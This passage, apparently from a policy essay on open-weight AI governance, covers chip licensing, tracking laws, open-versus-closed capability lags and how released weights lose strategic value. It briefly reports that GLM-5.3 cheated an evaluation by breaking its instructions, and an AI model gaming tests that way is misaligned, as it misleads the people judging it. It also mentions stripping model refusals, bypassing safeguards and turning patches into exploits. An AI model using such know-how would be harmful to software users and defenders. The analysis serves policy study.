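Gomes says these rules would not restrict what people may build or how they deploy it, so they would not stop someone from running a published model with its refusals removed. The rule on registered copies is also hard to reconcile with open weights, because a developer cannot tie a model to particular machines once anyone can download a usable file. The software that Gomes cites as part of the foundation is at an early stage. One system, Keyfort, has moved protected programs holding up to 16 kilobytes of data between machines. Mistral Large 4, at 4 bits per weight,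 is about 33 million times that size.

Gomes also suggests capping how much computation chips may do without attestation, partly to stop people from removing safeguards. But removing DeepSeek V3's refusals would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP by the earlier estimate, and one chip can do more than 40,000 times as much in a month. A cap low enough to prevent this would limit each chip to about a minute of unattested work a month.

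A quota could still limit large uses without identifying the model. A customer licensed to run at most 500 chips could not process the conversations of 50 million people, whichever weights the chips held. Limiting scale is probably the most that hardware checks could do about released weights. But most existing designs deal with training, and Ansari finds no comprehensive framework for governing inference.

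### Chips already sold and chips made elsewhere

Nvidia says that "tens of millions of GPUs" are in service in countries approved to buy them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The company made the claim to argue that smuggling is insignificant and gave no breakdown by type, so the number that can run a large model may be much smaller. The same article reports that five-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100 have tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, so many chips sold in 2026 will probably still be useful in 2031.

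Gomes accepts that old chips will work outside any scheme for years, but compares the change to the end of leaded petrol, when governments tightened the standard for new production and let the old stock run down. The comparison partly holds. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year and every new chip has a lock, unlocked chips will supply a quarter of the total after two years and 6 per cent after four, even if nobody retires any. That is good progress for a government worried about giant training runs, but if the worry is released weights, the number of unlocked chips matters more than their share. A small group needs only one eight-chip server, and one per cent of 20 million chips is 200,000, enough for 25,000 such servers.

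Firmware updates could bring some old chips into a location scheme if their owners installed the updates. Smugglers have no reason to install them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Locks that need new circuits would cover almost none of the old chips.

An American rule also could not make Huawei put locks on its chips. Beijing already discourages companies from buying American AI chips, although Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* mentions official exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. A remote off-switch would give Beijing another reason to avoid American chips. Ansari warns that the United States and its allies may lose their hold on chipmaking before the mechanisms that take longest to develop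 are ready. China could require checks in its own chips, but it would decide what those checks looked for.

### Power, privacy and broken locks

Licences would make it easier for governments to abuse their control over computing. Gomes also cites a warning that even allied countries might avoid chips with a remote off-switch. As safeguards, Gomes proposes that several governments must agree before anyone can slow a chip or revoke its licence. Independent auditors could check a log of every such action, rules would expire unless renewed, and civil society groups would have seats on the oversight body.

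If a majority of the governments has to approve each renewal, a deadlock switches off the chips. Requiring a majority vote to withhold renewal would instead keep them running during a deadlock, which would protect customers better but weaken the control. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

Chips could protect customers' privacy by combining their records into a single statement, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of compute to train. But Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible. Monitoring data can also reach people it was not meant for. The Israeli firm Lava found 32 banned B300 chips in China Telecom's network through an Nvidia health-monitoring tool that outsiders can often access, sometimes without a password. The discovery was useful for export enforcement, but companies could use the same method to spy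 on their competitors.

The locks may also fail. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's protected mode for ordinary processors. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid a licence to look for faults in the firmware. A well-funded criminal group could extract keys by measuring a chip's power use, or disturb its voltage so that a licence check gives the wrong result, and a state laboratory could edit the circuits directly. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against such attacks.

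Ansari replies that laborious physical attacks do not scale to thousands of chips, so an imperfect lock can still be useful. This is persuasive for frontier training but much less so for a published model, because a group needs to break the locks on only eight chips to run one privately.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The chip industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, opposed it in March 2026 as untested and possibly unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, has since said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

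The bill gained support in November after reports about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation over alleged smuggling. The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained it, but that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

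The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March, which gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. That version counted "periodic on-site audits" as a security mechanism, so the department could accept visits instead of a new function in the chip. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could prepare for periodic visits and wants them to be random or at very short notice.

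On 30 November, before Congress had acted, Nvidia announced that some specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, which until then had been voluntary. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, at most half a per cent of the stock that Nvidia claims. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites but has not disclosed any penalties for those that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

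Neither the act nor Fleet Intelligence would disable a smuggled chip or affect a chip that stays where it belongs and runs a published model. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require every advanced chip to verify an operating licence before going online. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms fully, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If that work had begun in April 2026, the chips would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

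## How fast released weights lose strategic value

By the time chips that check an operating licence become common, if they ever do, the models published in 2026 will be at least about five years old, and newer ones will outperform them at almost everything. The older models may still be a concern, depending on what a model loses as it ages.

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a bomb core loses less than 0.2 per cent of its plutonium-239 to decay in half a century. Other parts age faster. Many weapons use tritium, a form of hydrogen with a half-life of 12 years, to boost the explosion, and the owner has to keep replacing it. But a well-maintained old bomb still deters a rival with newer bombs, because those bombs don't protect the rival's cities.

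### What a half-life can mean

A weights file doesn't decay if someone occasionally copies it to a fresh disk. Its absolute capability, meaning what the model can do on a fixed task with fixed hardware and tools, stays the same, though better tools and fine-tuning can raise what people get out of it. Its relative value, meaning the advantage it gives against rivals and defenders who use newer models, can fall.

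Kimi K3.1 Pro fell further behind the best closed models in the month after its release without becoming less capable. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days it trailed them. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the model scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the best closed model scored 368, but K3.1 Pro still scored 337.

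The simplest model of relative value borrows the formula for radioactive decay:

V(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the number of months since a closed model first had the capability, and h is the strategic half-life, the time it takes for the strategic value to halve. A model at the frontier has a value of 1, and one released L months behind starts at 2^(−L/h). The table compares models released 4 and 8 months behind the frontier, for three assumed half-lives.

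| Assumed half-life | 4 months behind, at release | A year later | 8 months behind, at release | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 63% | 16% | 40% | 10% |
| 12 months | 79% | 40% | 63% | 31% |
| 24 months | 89% | 63% | 79% | 56% |

If the half-life is six months, the first model falls to a quarter of its full value eight months after release, and the second does so after four months. The second model's extra lag matters less if the half-life is long.

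To estimate h, researchers would have to measure the outcomes of contests as well as test scores. They could, for example, have one older model attack networks that defenders protect with the best current models, and repeat the exercise every few months. If the older model's success rate fell from 40 to 25 per cent in nine months, h would be 9 / log₂(40/25), or about 13 months. They would need to keep the attackers' hardware and tools the same throughout and study each use separately, since a model might lose its value to a software company much faster than to a swindler. There is no agreed estimate of h for any use. Researchers do measure lags, but these show only where a model starts on the curve, not how steeply the curve falls.

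The formula also assumes that all of a model's value comes from comparison with newer ones. If a share c does not, then

V(t) = c + (1 − c) × 2^(−t/h)

If half of a model's value does not decay (c = 0.5) and the rest has a half-life, h, of six months, the model released 4 months behind would keep 58 per cent of its full value a year later, compared with 16 per cent if all of its value decayed. For the most dangerous uses, c may matter more than h.

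### Lags measured in 2026

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of them. Under a stricter test, which requires the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI's earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

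The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, reported a longer lag on 1 May. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

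and a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. V4 Pro came out close to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI's scale also suggests that an ageing model loses its usefulness for the hardest work long before it does for routine work. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so this gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better. V4 Pro should therefore succeed about 7 per cent of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, but about 88 per cent of the time on one that GPT-5.5 solves 99 per cent of the time.

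Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking. Its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The main network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

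Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published on 16 June 2026, is the best case for comparing methods because several testers examined it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched it with one closed model overall and a newer one in hacking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's main index. For CAISI's results, the lags below are the time between the release of the matched closed model and the release of GLM-5.2.

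| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Hacking (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 months |
| All fields (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 6 months |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |

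Later models have not settled the matter. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months but shows a large gap in hacking ability. On the 32-step network, K3 reached step 17 on average, up from step 11 for GLM-5.2, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. A separate test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 cases on average.

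In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, was 6-7 months behind. Of the models that followed, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the general index, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon published its weights in December.

### Why the figures differ

Part of the disagreement about the lag comes from the timing of closed model releases. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. That was slightly above GPT-5, released in August 2025, and slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. Treating K2.6 as equal to GPT-5 puts it more than eight months behind, while counting from the release of the first closed model to beat it gives a lag of five months. Closed developers release their best models months apart, so a difference of a few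 points on an index can change the estimated lag by months.

Estimates of the lag also depend on when it is measured. Raschka's headline figures are for the day an open model is released, when its lag is shortest. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day of the period, including days when the best open model had been out for weeks and closed developers had moved further ahead.

The choice of benchmarks probably matters more than either. CAISI estimated that, on the results DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was level with models only two months old. CAISI's own suite, which it fixed in advance, included two tests whose questions were not public. V4 Pro did badly on both, scoring 44 per cent on one, a programming test, against 78 for GPT-5.5. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers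 can train for a public test, intentionally or not. The post also cautions that people running private tests often use outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make an open model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this by running the DeepSeek and Z.ai models on cloud servers it controlled. In its technical paper, DeepSeek acknowledges a longer lag than its chosen results suggest, about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier, as CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes.

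GLM-5.2's results in the two AISI tests suggest that lags tend to be longer on longer tasks. AISI treats its networks as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The reason a model gets stuck may not matter much to someone who wants to know whether it can break into a company.

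Easy tests hide the gap between open and closed models. In November the Israeli company A Security had seven models hunt for flaws planted in web applications, and two Chinese open-weight models matched or beat five closed ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws and Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86 per cent. Each application had 14 flaws, so the difference was about one flaw per application. Anthropic's models, which lead the general indexes, were not in the test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports an evaluation in which the model broke its instructions. A tester who doesn't notice such cheating will credit the model with skill it may lack.

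The private tests and long tasks seem the better guide for judging misuse, and they suggest a lag of six to eight months, longer than the two to four that developers and public indexes often imply. That lag is measured only against models the public can use, and a closed developer may have had a better model in its own data centre for months.

It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. AISI found that it shrank in hacking between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI found that it grew slightly overall. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, forecasts a gap of as much as nine months, because Chinese companies are losing their rented chips and American companies are getting better at blocking distillation. It cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has already postponed releases for lack of chips. The nine-month figure is a trade-press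 forecast, and K3.1 Pro's 64 days do not yet support it.

### The access and performance effects

Such a lag can last for years while everyone's models improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Cheaper chips and better algorithms let more developers afford a given capability (the access effect). They also let the biggest spenders get more capability for their money (the performance effect), so the frontier advances while other developers reach its earlier level.

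With the eight-month halving time used earlier, a run that took 5,500 chips takes 690 two years later, which many more companies can afford. But a company that still has 5,500 chips can then do the equivalent of a run eight times as large. A smaller company stays behind as long as it has no more than an eighth of the leader's chips, however good both become.

In practice, followers have caught up faster than this arithmetic suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of its (admittedly speculative) figure for GPT-5. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, algorithmic progress would take 28 months to make up an elevenfold difference. K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the index in less than six months. Distillation, published research and tuning for public benchmarks may each explain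 some of this.

Publishing weights increases the access effect much more than efficiency gains do, because recipients don't have to train the model. The performance effect then reduces the published model's relative value. The performance effect matters more when a use requires beating an opponent, and the access effect matters more when it only requires reaching a fixed standard.

At a constant lag, open-weight models pass every threshold that the frontier passes, a few months later. Business use is an example of such a fixed standard. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the frontier when its weights came out in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026, only about a month less. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do much of the programming and agent work that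 made Anthropic rich. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but the contrast holds.

Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest developers should look for dangerous capabilities and warn others about them, since these developers will usually discover them first, and that governments should use the time before the capabilities spread to prepare for many people having them.

### Which harms fade

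The strategic value of released weights declines most clearly in hacking. An attack on a known flaw stops working on any machine that has the fix, and defenders with newer models can find flaws before attackers with older ones do. If all software improved at the pace of the best-maintained browsers, an attacker using a 2026 model might find little to attack in 2031.

A security fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 repairs that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had published in its source code but not yet sent to users. The model used them to identify the flaws and build attacks that could read files and steal passwords from anyone who opened a web page. It succeeded against six recent releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Each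 attack is useful only until the update arrives, but the model can use the next set of repairs to build new ones. The model's ability to turn published repairs into attacks will stay useful until developers hide their repairs better or shorten the delay between publishing them and sending them to users. Giving defenders a newer model does not by itself do either.

Low prices also help an older model hold its value. AISI estimates that one full attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. V4 Pro got less far per attempt, and repeated failures may alert a real defender, but many targets have nobody watching. Some targets also rarely get updates. A hospital scanner or a factory controller may run the same software for ten years, and an old model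 remains almost as useful against such devices.

Released weights probably lose their value for fraud more slowly than for attacks on well-maintained software. Email filters can improve as models do, but a lonely pensioner is not much harder to deceive than a year ago. Weights may lose almost no value for surveillance of a population, because the people being monitored are not competing with the government. A better model would let the government catch subtler dissent, but the old one would still catch obvious dissent. Weights lose value fastest in military use. If two armies rely on models to plan against each other, the one with last year's model may lose much as it would have with no model at all.

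The strongest case against the decay claim is a model that could guide a novice through producing a dangerous virus. Its instructions would work as well in ten years as today, because the virus would be the same, and a rival's better model would not change that. In the formula, c is close to 1. The value could still fall if companies that make DNA to order screened every customer, or if governments stockpiled vaccines and cleaned the air in public buildings. But someone has to fund and carry out these measures, and frontier models can improve for years without that happening.

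It is uncertain how much of this applies to the models now in circulation. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so the result is evidence of weak safeguards but provides little evidence about whether the model could help.

### The defenders' window

When a capability appears first in closed models, defenders have what AISI calls preparation time, a period in which attackers without access cannot use the capability. The best evidence that defenders can use this time comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic said it was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software,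 according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Less than five months after the announcement, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider comparably dangerous.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and gains if customers distrust open weights. Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months would also place GLM-5.3 at or somewhat below the level of Mythos Preview, so open weights may have taken longer to match Mythos's full abilities than Fasano and colleagues imply. Still, the programme gave defenders a head start over attackers that they would not otherwise have had.

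Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. This lengthened the window slightly, adding 8 per cent to a lag of six months. Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to get past those safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, so the delay seems to have been more useful for the extra time than for the safety work.

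Open-weight models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that whatever stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

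They may both be right about different systems. Let u be the time in which defenders fix half of the systems that are still exposed. When the open-weight model arrives after a lag of L months, they will have fixed a share of

1 − 2^(−L/u)

For software with automatic updates, u might be two months. Defenders could then fix 75 per cent of systems with a lag of 4 months, and 94 per cent with a lag of 8 months. For hospital equipment, u might be two years, and the same lags would let them fix 11 and 21 per cent. Doubling the lag helps in both cases, but most hospital equipment would still be unfixed when the attackers get the model.

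Once 10,000 vulnerabilities have been found, the maintainers of the affected software, many of them volunteers, still have to write, check and distribute each repair. Defenders outside the programme could not use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems. A small company may get its first capable closed model only when that model goes on general sale, and it might then have only weeks to find and fix its flaws before an open-weight equivalent appears.

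Governments act even more slowly. Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act since May 2025, longer than any lag measured this year for a leading open-weight model. The White House's review process for new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones, so officials are not using the lag to examine the open-weight models that will catch up. No one can know in advance how long the lag will last. AISI warns that its figure of 4 to 7 months does not predict when an open-weight model will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and a theft of weights could end the lag at any time.

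The lag falls furthest short of the time needed to prepare defenses in biology. Companies developed the first Covid-19 vaccines faster than any earlier vaccine, but the first approval of a fully tested one still came almost eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Making and distributing enough doses for most of the world took at least another year. Six months is enough time to decide to build vaccine factories or require checks on DNA orders, but much too short to complete the factories or put the checks in place.
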